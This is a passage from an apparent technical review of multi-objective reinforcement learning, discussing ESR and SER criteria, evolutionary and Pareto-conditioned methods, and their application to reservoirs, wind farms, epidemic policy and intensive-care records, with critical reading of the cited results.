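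Some of this difficulty is inherent in the problem. Tian, Peng and Fain (2022) show in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that even approximately maximising the expected geometric mean is computationally intractable, including in problems small enough to list every state in a table. Bias is a further problem for learning programs. Peng, Pauwels and Baier warn in *Multi-Objective Utility Actor Critic with Utility Critic for Nonlinear Utility Function* that single-objective methods often introduce it when engineers apply them to ESR.

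### Why learning under SER is also hard

Under SER, an agent may need to consider runs other than its current one. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a spaceship that carries goods to another planet and returns with the payment. On each leg, the indirect route always succeeds but is slow, the direct route is faster and succeeds 90% of the time, and teleporting is instantaneous and succeeds 85% of the time. The aim is to finish as quickly as possible with an overall success rate of at least 88%, a requirement that makes sense only for averages because a single trip either succeeds or fails.

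The best policy is to go out by the direct route and return by the indirect one. It succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average. Ding and colleagues tested Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state, and it found this policy in only one of 20 training runs. In 13 runs, it settled on the reverse order, which is dominated because it has the same success rate but takes 19.9 units. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020) had already shown in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that methods of this kind can end up with a dominated policy when transitions are random.

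The program makes its error at the second planet, where it chooses the direct route home because that route is faster than the indirect one and succeeds 90% of the time, which meets the limit. This choice doesn't count the ships that never reached the second planet. Taking the direct route both ways succeeds only 81% of the time, which is below the limit, so the program has to take the slow route out.

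Ding and colleagues tried three remedies. They also ran each method with a learning rate that fell to zero, so later results changed the estimates less and less. The table shows how many of 20 training runs found the best policy.

| Method | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | 1 | 0 | Ignores ships lost on the first leg |
| Penalty for each lost ship | 10 | 20 | Found it in none of 20 runs when an extra state delayed the penalty |
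| Statistics from all runs | 15 | 20 | Found it in none of 20 runs when the travel times of the two legs were swapped |
| Choosing a complete policy before departure | 14 | 20 | Has to try every policy |

Without a falling learning rate, a few lucky trips can lift the estimate for a bad policy above 88%. But the falling rate also made standard Q-learning settle on the wrong policy in all 20 runs. Choosing a complete policy in advance avoids the error at the second planet. This is practical for the spaceship, which has only nine deterministic policies, but the reservoir with 120 states has 3¹²⁰, too many to try. Ding and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is ready for real applications, and recommend research on algorithms that adjust the policy as a whole.

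*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) takes an approach of this kind, using the frequencies at which a policy visits each state and takes each action. Average rewards are weighted sums of these frequencies, so if the utility function is concave, finding the best frequencies is a convex optimisation problem, in which any local optimum is also a global one.

The same method covers ESR using augmented states. At each step, it replaces the reward with the change in utility, u(**R** + **r**) − u(**R**). These changes add up to the utility of the whole run. For instance, suppose utility is the lower of the two totals and the rewards are (3, 0) and then (0, 3). The lower total stays at 0 after the first step and rises to 3 after the second, so the changes are 0 and 3, which add up to the run's utility of 3. Users can also apply one utility function to each run and another to the averages of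 the results, which earlier methods for learning from fixed records could not do.

The choice of utility function affected safety in one simulation, which involved a walking robot. When the utility rewarded forward movement relative to effort, with most of the emphasis on saving effort, the robot fell in 21.3% of runs. Adding a utility for staying upright reduced this to 1.7%.

Kim and colleagues' method learns from fixed records, so the agent doesn't have to experiment on a real system. However, the records must cover combinations of states and earlier rewards. A dam operator may have many records of a half-full lake in August but few from years when the farms had already lost much of their water. The method can't learn a good response to situations missing from the data, and covering enough combinations gets harder with more objectives. The experiments were all simulations, so it is still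 unclear whether operational records are varied enough.

### When random choice is unacceptable

Kim and colleagues also trained a taxi to serve two groups of passengers fairly. The ESR policy served both groups in every run. The SER policy served only one group in each run, chosen at random, so the groups did equally well only on average. The researchers could also train policies in between, which served both groups in some runs and one group in the others. In a simulated maze with three goals, the SER policy did better on average than the ESR policy, but its results varied much more from run to run.

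Whether the SER taxi is fair depends on whether the same people travel every day. If they do, a bad day may not matter much. But someone who needs a taxi once, on a day when it serves only the other group, gets no benefit from the average. The video company can choose at random between two ways of scheduling its work because no single video matters very much.

Hayes and colleagues' objections to treating patients at random and opening dam gates at random involve two problems. One is that people may object to a lottery, whatever the odds. A council can avoid this by following A one year and B the next, which gives the same long-run average as a coin toss.

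The other problem is that one of the outcomes may be intolerable, and alternation doesn't solve that. If policy B gives the town too little flood protection, the town will still be underprotected every second year. Before mixing policies, the council should therefore consider whether it would accept each one if it were certain to be used, and exclude any it would not, however small its probability. This test is not enough for policies that choose at random at every step, because a sequence of gate settings drawn partly from A and partly from B may lead to a flood that neither policy would cause alone.

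The available algorithms make this harder. Ding and colleagues consider methods that adjust the policy as a whole promising for SER, but note that most of them produce stochastic policies. Engineers may have to modify these methods for applications that require deterministic policies.

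## Water, energy and epidemics: comparing policies in a simulator

Once the council has chosen between SER and ESR and decided whether to permit random choice, an engineer has to compute the policies the council will choose from. Nobody can let a learning program experiment on a real dam or epidemic, so researchers in these fields use simulators, which calculate what would happen to the lake or the population under each policy. Bad policies can look good if the simulator is poor, and the engineer can also miss good policies by searching poorly.

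### Three ways to compute a set of policies

The simplest way is to run any existing single-objective solver repeatedly, computing the best policy for a different weighted sum of the objectives each time. But each weighting needs a full run, many weightings return the same policy, and none returns a policy like D. For the four reservoir policies, thirty runs with weights on water evenly spaced from 0 to 1 would return A 18 times, B four times and C eight times.

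Evolutionary search improves many policies at once. Each policy is a function with adjustable numbers, such as a small neural network that takes the water level and returns an amount to release. The program simulates a population of these policies. It favours the ones that no other policy dominates, especially where the front has few policies so far, and varies them to produce the next population. The search can find D because it never adds the objectives together, but it can't guarantee that no better policies exist.

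A *preference-conditioned policy* is a single trained policy that takes the desired trade-off as an input. The council could enter weights, such as 0.6 for water and 0.4 for flood safety, or a target result, such as (5, 4.4). Learning about one trade-off also helps the program with similar ones, and changing the trade-off requires only a new input. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls for policies that can handle different tasks and scenarios as well as different preferences. One of its examples is a robot that should move fast when energy is abundant and carefully when energy is scarce.

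### Evolutionary search on a small dam

Hayes and colleagues compared evolutionary search with repeated weighting on a simulated dam. The state is the amount of water in the lake, and the action is the amount to release. The objectives are again water supply and flood safety. On average, less water flows into the lake than users need.

Their evolutionary method, Multi-Objective Natural Evolution Strategies (MONES), uses a network with 50 hidden neurons. It stores a mean and standard deviation for each adjustable number in the network, so every random draw from these distributions produces a different policy. In each iteration, the program drew 50 policies, simulated each ten times and ranked them by their average results. Undominated policies ranked highest, followed by those that would be undominated if the top group were removed, and so on. Policies with distant neighbours got a bonus.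 The program then adjusted the means and standard deviations to make highly ranked policies more likely. After 30 iterations, 48 of the 50 policies came close to the front, and 11 were undominated.

Hayes and colleagues then ran a single-objective version of the method 30 times with randomly chosen weights. Most of the results clustered around one outcome, with a score of about −1.0 for flooding and −10.7 for water demand. MONES found a wider range of outcomes in a single training run. With the same settings for both methods, the MONES run takes 15,000 simulations of the dam, and the 30 single-objective runs take 450,000.

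This is good evidence that repeated weighting can waste effort. However, the figure of 48 out of 50 shows only that the policies were about equally good, because the front consists of the best policies among those 50. They could all be some way from the true front. Hayes and colleagues attribute the wider spread to the bonus for distant neighbours. Differences in scale may also have contributed to the bunching, since the typical demand score was about ten times as large as the flood score. Rescaling both first might have produced more variety.

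### Pareto Conditioned Networks step by step

With MONES, users must simulate a newly drawn policy to find out what it will achieve. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) proposed a method that lets the user ask for a particular result. A Pareto Conditioned Network (PCN) takes as input the current state, the total reward vector the user still wants, and the number of steps left. For each action, it returns a confidence score that the action will lead to that total in that time.

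Suppose a run on the reservoir lasts three months and earns (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 0), for a total of (6, 4) without discounting. Training then works as follows:

1. The program chooses actions at random for the first few runs and records what happens.
2. It turns each month into a training example. The first month's gate setting becomes the correct answer for that month's state with three months left and (6, 4) wanted. The second month's setting is the answer with two months left and (4, 3) wanted, and the third month's with one month left and (3, 0) wanted.
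3. The network learns to predict the recorded action from the three inputs. This is ordinary classification, like labelling photographs, except that the labels are actions.
4. The program picks an undominated result from its records and raises the target for one objective by a random amount, up to one standard deviation of that objective among the undominated results. It might ask for (6.7, 4), for example. The network acts, and the program subtracts each reward from the target as the run proceeds.
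5. The program adds the new runs to its records and discards others to stay within a fixed limit. It prefers to keep results that are on or near the current front and far from their neighbours.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until training ends. After that, the network always chooses the action in which it has the most confidence.

Single-objective learning programs often become unstable because their estimates of the best action keep changing during training. PCN avoids this because the recorded action is always the correct answer for the result it led to. It also doesn't use weighted sums, so it can find policies like D. Reymond and colleagues tested this on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard problem in which a submarine trades fuel for treasure. PCN found all ten policies on the problem's front, most of which can't be found with any weighted sum. A competing method that trains a separate policy for each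 weighting found only the two extremes, although its hypervolume was 98% of PCN's. In tests with two to nine objectives, MONES matched or beat PCN on a measure of the worst gap in the front with up to four objectives, but did worse than PCN with five or more.

PCN's main weakness is that it is trained as if repeating an action will reproduce the result, even when the result depended on chance. If the operator kept the lake full in a year without storms, those gate settings would be recorded with a flood safety score that was due to the weather. If a council then asked for the same result, PCN could choose the same settings and the lake could flood. PCN also subtracts rewards from the target when it is in use, so it needs to receive rewards after deployment, as policies with augmented states do.

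### The Hoa Binh reservoir

Researchers have applied all three approaches to the Hoa Binh reservoir on the Da River in Vietnam. It can store about 6 billion cubic metres of water for a 1,920-megawatt power station and also protects Hanoi from floods.

Castelletti, Pianosi and Restelli (2013), in *A multiobjective reinforcement learning approach to water resources systems operation*, developed a policy conditioned on weights nine years before PCN. They extended fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly fits a model to estimates of how good each decision is in each state, by adding the weights to the model's inputs. One training process then covers every weighted sum, but the method can't find policies like D. Pianosi, Castelletti and Restelli (2013), in *Tree-based fitted Q-iteration*, describe the same idea. The resulting front was about as accurate as one from repeated single-objective runs.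 The method beat an approach that adjusts a policy's parameters by simulation, except when engineers already knew what form the operating rule should take.

*Curses, tradeoffs, and scalable management* (Giuliani, Castelletti and colleagues, 2016) compared evolutionary search with stochastic dynamic programming, the traditional method for managing reservoirs. Dynamic programming works backwards from the final time step using a form of the Bellman equation. It becomes impractical beyond two or three reservoirs because each added reservoir multiplies the number of possible combinations of water levels. It also needs a probability model for every piece of information the policy uses, such as yesterday's inflow, and each run optimizes only one weighted sum of the objectives.

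Evolutionary multi-objective direct policy search (EMODPS) sets the daily release using a flexible function of the date, the stored water, the previous day's inflow and the flow in two neighbouring rivers. An evolutionary algorithm adjusts the function by simulating its results for 1962 to 1969, a period that includes normal, wet and dry years. EMODPS took about 50 minutes to approximate the whole front well. Dynamic programming took about 45 minutes for each weighting, so covering the front as thoroughly would have required 40 weightings and 30 hours. Even after carefully tuning the weights, Giuliani and colleagues got only four useful policies from dynamic programming, and the evolutionary policies dominated them.

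Some of this advantage comes from extra information, because the dynamic programming policies used only the date and the stored water. Being able to use more information is a practical benefit of the method, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better search. The form of the function also matters. Functions built from bell-shaped curves reached 75% of the best known scores in every run, while neural networks often fell short.

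The front also depends on how Giuliani and colleagues measured flooding. For each day, they squared the amount by which the water level in Hanoi exceeded 9.5 metres, then averaged the results, so one day at 40 centimetres above the threshold counts as much as 16 days at 10 centimetres. They note that long floods can break dykes, but they left out duration because dynamic programming could not have handled it. Their measure may therefore make a policy that causes long, shallow floods look safer than it is.

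### The Nile and other river basins

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) tests newer learning methods on a simulation of the Nile. Each month for 20 years, a policy sets how much water four dams release: the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam, Roseires and Sennar in Sudan, and the High Aswan Dam in Egypt. The four objectives are to limit irrigation shortages in Egypt, limit them in Sudan, keep enough water behind the High Aswan Dam to generate power, and produce hydropower in Ethiopia. The table shows results averaged over five training runs.

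| Method | Hypervolume compared with EMODPS | Policies in the final set |
|---|---|---|
| EMODPS | 100% | 327 |
| GPI-LS | 68% | 41 |
| PCN | 10% | 51 |
| CAPQL | 1% | 9 |

Osika and colleagues write in the text that CAPQL also reached 10–11%, but their own hypervolume figures give about 1%.

GPI-LS and CAPQL look only for policies that are best for some weighted sum of the objectives. PCN has no such restriction, but GPI-LS still covered far more of the front. An algorithm that can represent policies like D gains little from this if its search never gets near the front. For both PCN and GPI-LS, combining the five runs gave a larger set of policies than a typical single run, so each run probably explored a different part of the front.

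The methods used different amounts of simulation. Osika and colleagues trained the learning methods for 200,000 simulated months and allowed EMODPS 20,000 evaluations. If each evaluation covers the full 20 years, EMODPS had 4.8 million months, or 24 times as much. The researchers chose both limits based on when results stopped improving, so longer training might not have closed the gap. But we can't tell from the table which method learns more from the same amount of simulation.

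EMODPS's lead does not seem to be limited to the Nile. *MORL4Water* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) added the Susquehanna River in the United States and found that most learning methods again did worse than EMODPS, especially in problems with more dimensions. Evolutionary search is therefore the better first choice for an engineer managing a river basin, even though much of the recent research is about conditioned networks.

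Better forecasts can also improve a policy. *Reinforcement learning of multi-timescale forecast information for designing operating policies* (Zanutto, Ficchì and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that selects the most useful forecasts while designing the operating policy. With the forecasts now available, it tended to select short-range ones. Long-range forecasts would ideally be more informative, but they are less accurate. These results all come from simulations. *Learning Multi-Agent Reservoir Cooperative Operations Over Multi-Relational Directed Acyclic Graph* (2026), which presents a method for coordinating several reservoirs, notes that the method has not yet been validated in real reservoir systems.

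### Power and wear in wind farms

Hayes and colleagues describe a conflict in wind farms between producing power and limiting the strain that shortens a turbine's life. This strain is much harder to measure than the electricity from a hydropower release, which engineers can calculate. Upstream turbines leave a wake of slower wind for those behind them. Operators can turn the upstream turbines slightly away from the wind to deflect it, which may increase the farm's total output but puts more strain on the turned turbines.

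Operators often combine power and strain in a weighted sum and choose the weights from experience. Hayes and colleagues would prefer to give them a range of control strategies, from those that protect the turbines to those that maximise power. However, it is still an open problem how control actions affect the many different loads on a turbine and how those loads affect future costs. Until someone solves it, a front can show how much strain an operator accepts for more power, but not what that strain will cost.

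### Belgium after the first lockdown

In an epidemic, the costs of intervention are even harder to measure. In *Multi-Objective Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control*, Wan, Zhang and Song (2020) rely on experts to supply the cost of each level of restrictions, for example from its effect on unemployment. Their method, which they applied to COVID-19 in China, repeats a single-objective search with different weights on infections and the cost of restrictions. At each decision, it uses the latest data to update its estimates of how infectious the disease is and how well each level of restrictions works. It then simulates the policy for each weighting and shows officials the likely costs and their uncertainty. A few weightings are enough because officials only have to choose the next level of restrictions.

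*Exploring the Pareto Front of Multi-Objective COVID-19 Mitigation Policies Using Reinforcement Learning* (Reymond, Hayes and colleagues, 2022) applied PCN to Belgium's exit from its first lockdown. It used a model that had informed Belgian policymakers during the epidemic. The model divides the population into ten age groups and simulates their contacts at home, work, school and elsewhere. Each week from 4 May to the end of August 2020, the policy set the share of normal contacts to permit at work, at school and in leisure. The original PCN could only choose from a list of actions, so Reymond and colleagues changed the network to output these three shares directly.

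PCN's policies dominated almost all of the 100 comparison policies, which kept restrictions at a constant level. Some led to over 20,000 fewer hospitalisations for the same social burden. Most of this improvement may come from timing, since PCN's policies can change restrictions every week. The comparison doesn't show whether PCN is better than other methods that can adjust restrictions.

Reymond and colleagues measured social burden by the number of contacts that people missed. Under their strictest policies, each person missed more than a thousand contacts in four months. This measure is easy to understand, but it gives equal weight to all contacts, whether an encounter on a bus or a visit to a grandparent. It also favours policies that let more people become infected, because the published formula counts missed contacts between two people who have never been infected or between two who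 have recovered, but not between one of each. If 10% of every age group had recovered and nobody else had been infected, the same restrictions would count as 18% less burdensome than before the epidemic.

Some policies looked good only because the simulation stopped at the end of August. They lifted restrictions too early, but hospitalisations began to rise only just before the end, so the total stayed low. PCN also found policies with similar scores that did not cause this late rise, and a government that saw only the scores could not have told the two kinds apart. Reymond and colleagues noticed the problem because infections rise before hospitalisations do. Running the simulation longer or penalising the number of people infected on the last day would probably have exposed it too.

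The policies also didn't deliver exactly what the user requested. The average shortfall was equivalent to about 1,060 additional hospitalisations when the model had no randomness and 3,630 when it did. Reymond and colleagues give these figures in the opposite order, but that order doesn't match their error rates.

### One simulator for many countries

Chen and Zilka (2025) designed the simulator in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL* to work for many countries. They collected data on government measures, infections and deaths in 176 countries from 2020 to 2022. The simulator divides the population into susceptible, protected, infected, quarantined and dead people, and adds random variation to the flows between these groups. In 50-day episodes, a PCN policy sets the strength of closures, vaccination and quarantine, each from 0 to 10. The three objectives are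 to reduce infections, deaths and economic impact.

To check the simulator, Chen and Zilka compared its total number of infections with the recorded total. The error was 0.29 for the United Kingdom, meaning the simulated total was off by 29%. It was 0.31 for Argentina, 0.38 for Italy, 0.49 for Vietnam, 0.79 for New Zealand and 0.91 for the United States. Predicting no infections at all would give an error of 1, so the result for the United States is barely better than that. Two older types of simulator had errors of about 250 and 480 for the United Kingdom. Chen and Zilka's simulator is a large improvement on these, but they were very inaccurate. Its accuracy also depends heavily on the assumed number of daily contacts, and raising that number from 10 to 11 increased the average error from 0.39 to 1.47.

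When choosing a policy, it matters most whether the simulated measures have realistic effects. Early in the epidemic, with 10 contacts a day and no restrictions, every 100 infected people cause about 20 new infections a day, while 14 recover. Closures of strength 3 cut daily contacts to 6.25 and new infections to 12.5, so the epidemic shrinks. A strength of just over 2 would stop its growth. If each step of closure reduced contacts only half as effectively, stopping the growth would need a strength of just over 4, and the economic cost would double.

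The published tests don't establish how strong the effect of closures should be in the simulator. The average error rose from 0.39 without closures to 0.9994 at strength 3, which suggests that the closures prevented almost all simulated infections. This mismatch is expected if the real data came from periods without restrictions, and in that case it isn't evidence of how well closures work in reality. If restrictions were in place, the simulator may be exaggerating their effect.

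### An economic index without prices

Chen and Zilka calculate economic impact as the strength of closures plus five times the product of quarantine strength and the infected share of the population. They chose five so that closures and quarantine of equal strength have the same impact when 20% of people are infected. They say they did not calibrate the index to real costs and use it mostly to compare strategies. But those comparisons also depend on how the index weighs closures against quarantine.

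Vaccination, for example, has no economic cost in this index. At full strength, it protects 0.5% of susceptible people a day, or about 22% in 50 days. But when Chen and Zilka sought the least economic damage, the resulting policy used no measures, and infections rose sharply. By their scores, full-strength vaccination alone would dominate that policy, because it would prevent infections at the same economic cost of zero.

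The index also penalizes quarantine only lightly early in an outbreak. When 1.5% of the population is infected, full-strength quarantine carries a penalty of about 0.75 a day. For every 100 infected people, 14 recover each day and quarantine removes another 10, which together exceed the 20 new infections. Achieving this with closures alone would carry a penalty of more than 2 a day. The learned policies tended to use all three measures at similar strengths, so they were probably not the best ones available in the simulator. A government that copied them would be relying on an arbitrary penalty for quarantine and an incomplete search for policies.

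Chen and Zilka also report that the cost index for controlling the disease was more than twice as high with 15 daily contacts as with 10, and nearly three times as high with 20. Dense cities plausibly need stricter measures, but the lost income might grow faster or slower than the index.

### The measles result

Chen and Zilka then adapted the simulator to measles in a community of 1,000 people with one initial case. They made the disease 4.5 times as infectious as COVID-19 and the vaccine 99% effective, but had too little data to check the results against real outbreaks. The middle column of the table follows from these rates if people still have ten contacts a day.

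| Vaccination coverage | Early new infections a day per 100 infected people | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | The outbreak ends without other measures |
| 90% | 10 | The outbreak is harder to contain |
| 85% | 14 | Infections persist without mild closures and quarantine |
| 80% | 19 | Infections keep rising without stronger and longer measures |

Reducing coverage from 85% to 80% tripled the economic cost of the measures needed to control the outbreak. Since 12 of every 100 infected people recover each day, the outbreak grows when coverage is below about 87.5%. This threshold follows from the rates that Chen and Zilka entered, not from the program's learning.

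The paper presents the result as support for the World Health Organization's recommended coverage of 95%. But it also reports that additional measures become necessary only at 85% or below, so the simulation doesn't single out 95%. The finding that costs rise quickly below the threshold is more useful. They rise because new infections have to be reduced by a larger amount as coverage declines. The exact factor of three depends on the economic index and the assumed effect of closures.

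### What a simulated front can tell a government

A simulated front can reveal that a policy is wasteful. If constant restrictions lead to many more hospitalisations than well-timed ones with the same burden, a government has good reason to look for better timing, even if it doubts the exact numbers. Some errors don't affect this kind of conclusion. If a simulator overstated every flood score by the same percentage, A, B, C and D would all stay on the front. But if it overstated only D's score, as 4.4 instead of 2.9, B would actually dominate D.

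Errors in the simulated effect of closures can be of this more serious kind, because they affect strict policies more than lenient ones. Chen and Zilka recommend using their simulator to compare the consequences of policies, not to predict exact case numbers. This advice is sensible if the simulated effects of the measures are about right, but otherwise the comparisons can be as wrong as the case numbers.

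Searching thousands of policies makes the problem worse, since a policy can reach the front by luck or by exploiting a flaw in the simulator. Hayes and colleagues warn that learning programs often estimate a policy's value inaccurately, and recommend a separate, thorough evaluation of every policy before anyone chooses one. More runs of the same simulator can correct for luck, but to find flaws, engineers need a second simulator with different assumptions or new data from the real system. Wan and colleagues' method helps here because it updates the model before every decision.

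People may also respond to a policy in ways the simulator leaves out. Chen and Zilka assume that everyone complies with the measures, while in the Belgian model compliance builds up gradually. A government cannot use either model to predict whether people will still accept restrictions after several months.

Simulation can't determine whose interests should come first. On the Nile, choosing a point on the front means choosing how much water security Egypt should give up for electricity in Ethiopia, and the governments would have to negotiate that even if they all trusted the same model. In an epidemic, parents and café owners may disagree about whether to reopen schools or cafés first, and counting missed contacts can't resolve the disagreement because it gives both kinds of contact the same value. A government could recompute the front with several measures of burden, including ones proposed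 by the people who would bear it, and prefer policies that do well under all of them.

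## Medicine: learning trade-offs from patient records

Researchers can't simulate how a critically ill patient responds to treatment as well as engineers can simulate a reservoir, and a learning program can't try treatments on patients to find out which ones fail. Most researchers therefore use records of what doctors did and how their patients fared. Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Prediction*, a survey of 246 articles, that learning from such records avoids the ethical and practical problems of live experiments.

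Researchers also have to test a policy on records. *Off-policy evaluation* uses records made under one policy, here the doctors' decisions, to estimate how well a new policy would have done. This is difficult because a record contains the result of the treatment a patient received, but not the results of the alternatives.

### Reweighting past patients

One method, *weighted importance sampling* (WIS), gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. For each decision, it divides the new policy's probability of choosing the recorded treatment by the doctors' probability of choosing it. The patient's weight is the product of these ratios. Here is an invented example with two patients, each with two decisions.

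| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2 | 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5 |
| Second decision | 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 | 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2 |
| Weight | 3 | 1 |
| Survival | 1 | 0 |
| Days in hospital | 10 | 4 |

The estimated survival rate under the new policy is (3 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ 4, or 75%, compared with 50% in the records. The same weights give an average stay of 8.5 days instead of 7. Together, these estimates form a value vector, which suggests that the new policy saves more patients but lengthens the average stay. Because each record contains a patient's complete result, the weights can also be used to average a non-linear utility of that result, as ESR requires.

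Dividing by the total weight makes the estimate more stable but biases it when there are few patients. With only one patient, WIS returns that patient's result whatever the new policy is. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) calls WIS unbiased, but only the version that divides by the number of patients is unbiased, and only if the doctors sometimes chose each treatment the new policy might choose.

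The larger problem is that a few patients can get nearly all the weight. Researchers measure this with the *effective sample size*, (Σw)² ÷ Σw², where w is each patient's weight. In the example it is 16 ÷ 10, or 1.6 patients. The effective sample size can shrink quickly as the number of decisions grows. Sepsis researchers often divide three days of treatment into 18 four-hour steps. A patient's weight is then about 1,478 if the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the doctors to choose the recorded treatment at every step, and about 0.000004 if it is half as likely.

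*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, used records of 44,894 patients for one such estimate. The effective sample size was 93.6, or 0.21%, far below the 10% that researchers commonly recommend. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) evaluated a language model's policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The effective sample size was 2.1 out of 500 patients, and even a policy fitted to the doctors' own actions reached only 2.46.

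### Fitting a model of future results

*Fitted Q evaluation* (FQE) does without these weights. It fits a model Q(s, a) that predicts a patient's total future reward from their present state s and treatment a. For every recorded step, the program calculates a target for the model:

r + γE[Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the recorded reward, s′ is the recorded next state, and a′ is a treatment that the new policy might choose in s′. The program fits the model to these targets, recalculates the targets with the new model, and repeats. The estimated value of the policy is the model's average prediction for the patients' first states.

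FQE is more stable than WIS when the new policy differs greatly from the doctors' decisions. But it has to extrapolate the effect of any treatment that doctors rarely gave to similar patients, and those estimates can be consistently wrong. Confidence intervals don't necessarily reveal this error. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* notes that its intervals leave out the uncertainty from retraining the models.

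The two methods also assume that the records contain everything that affected both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes. Suppose doctors give a strong drug mainly to patients who look very ill, but nobody records how ill they look. The drug will seem to cause deaths, so a policy that avoids it will seem to save lives. This is called confounding, and *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that describing treatment as a Markov decision process does not remove it.

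Researchers can compare several estimators, but agreement is only weakly reassuring because the estimators all rely on this assumption. In the stroke study, FQE and a method that combines reweighting with a fitted model differed by 0.055, well above the researchers' limit of 0.02. After they adjusted the reward for confounding, the difference fell to 0.007. That agreement rules out one kind of error, but both estimates could still be wrong for the same reason.

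### Survival against length of stay

*Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (Bansal and Sharma, 2025) uses weighted importance sampling (WIS) and fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) to compare six methods on MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. The objectives were survival and a short stay. Three of the methods, PEDA DT and two versions of Conservative Pareto Q-Learning (CPQL), train preference-conditioned policies. PEDA DT uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models.

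Each of the three baselines learned one policy, with all objectives weighted equally. Behaviour cloning (BC) imitates the doctors. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers its estimates for treatments that the records don't contain. DDQN is a standard form of Q-learning with neural networks. The table shows some of the scores, where higher is better. "Interval" is the full width of the transformer's confidence interval.

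| Estimator | Weight on survival | Transformer | Interval | CQL | DDQN | BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIS | 0 | 0.909 | 0.015 | 0.883 | 0.664 | 0.904 |
| WIS | 0.4 | 0.560 | 0.307 | 0.883 | 0.664 | 0.561 |
| WIS | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.270 | 0.883 | 0.664 | 0.475 |
| WIS | 1 | 0.913 | 0.621 | 0.883 | 0.664 | 0.045 |
| FQE | 0 | 0.588 | 0.002 | 0.590 | 0.567 | 0.601 |
| FQE | 0.4 | 0.608 | 0.002 | 0.555 | 0.570 | 0.572 |
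| FQE | 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.001 | 0.546 | 0.571 | 0.565 |
| FQE | 1 | 0.529 | 0.002 | 0.502 | 0.574 | 0.529 |

Bansal and Sharma's tables don't fully support their conclusion that the transformer is more flexible than the baselines and keeps its high scores as preferences change. When only survival counts, the transformer has the highest WIS score, but its lead over CQL is only about one-twentieth the width of the confidence interval. Under FQE it scores 0.045 lower than DDQN, even though DDQN's training gave survival only half the weight.

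The transformer also does well at different weightings under the two estimators. Under WIS, it beats CQL when the weight on survival is 0 or is 0.6 or higher, and trails it from 0.1 to 0.5. Under FQE, it has the highest score of all six methods from 0.1 to 0.7, and trails DDQN from 0.8 upwards. The paper also reports that the transformer beat the two CPQL methods at nearly all weightings. That is true under FQE, but under WIS the transformer trails both methods at five of the eleven weightings.

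Some of the scores are hard to believe. For behaviour cloning on survival alone, WIS gives 0.045 and FQE gives 0.529, so unless the two use different scales, at least one is badly wrong. The WIS scores for CQL and DDQN are also puzzling. A fixed policy's score should change linearly as the weight moves from one objective to the other, as it does for all three baselines under FQE. But WIS gives CQL 0.883 and DDQN 0.664 at every weighting, which would require each policy to score exactly the same on survival as on length of stay. Bansal and Sharma don't explain this. If they scored these two policies with equal weights every time, the WIS comparisons with CQL and DDQN are valid only at equal weights.

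Equal weights are also the only setting the baselines were trained on, and the results there are nearly tied. The transformer scores 0.002 lower than CQL under WIS and 0.004 higher under FQE than DDQN, the best baseline by that measure.

Changing the weights on the objectives may not have the intended effect. Under WIS, the transformer scores 0.881 when the weight on survival is 0.5 and 0.560 when it is 0.4. If neither objective's score can exceed 1, the policy produced by entering 0.5 would still score at least 0.857 when evaluated with a weight of 0.4. A hospital that wanted a weight of 0.4 would therefore do much better by entering 0.5. Either the transformer responds badly to an input of 0.4 or the estimates are too noisy to tell, and the wide intervals make the second explanation plausible.

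The study shows that one network can accept any weighting, but not that patients would do better or that more would survive if doctors raised the weight on survival. To show that, researchers would need to train a baseline for each weighting and report survival and length of stay separately, next to the doctors' actual results.

### Showing doctors the alternatives

Two older studies used data less prone to confounding. Both used CATIE, an 18-month trial of schizophrenia drugs that assigned patients to a drug at random rather than by a doctor's judgement. Patients who did badly on the first drug could switch to a second, also assigned at random.

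*Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions* (Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, 2012) presents a method that computes the best treatment for every weighted sum of symptoms and weight gain at once. For a patient in a given condition, each drug's value at the last decision is a straight line when plotted against the relative importance given to symptoms, so the best drug changes only where two lines cross. The method shows the range of preferences for which each drug is best, without requiring patients to put a number on their own. A patient whose preference is near a boundary can see that two drugs are about equally good and choose the cheaper one.

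For patients whose first drug had not controlled their symptoms, clozapine was best unless they cared strongly about their weight. For those just starting treatment, olanzapine was best if only symptoms mattered and ziprasidone if only weight mattered, while perphenazine and quetiapine were not best at any weighting of the two. Lizotte and colleagues call such drugs globally dominated, although some may be undominated in the usual sense, like policy D for the reservoir.

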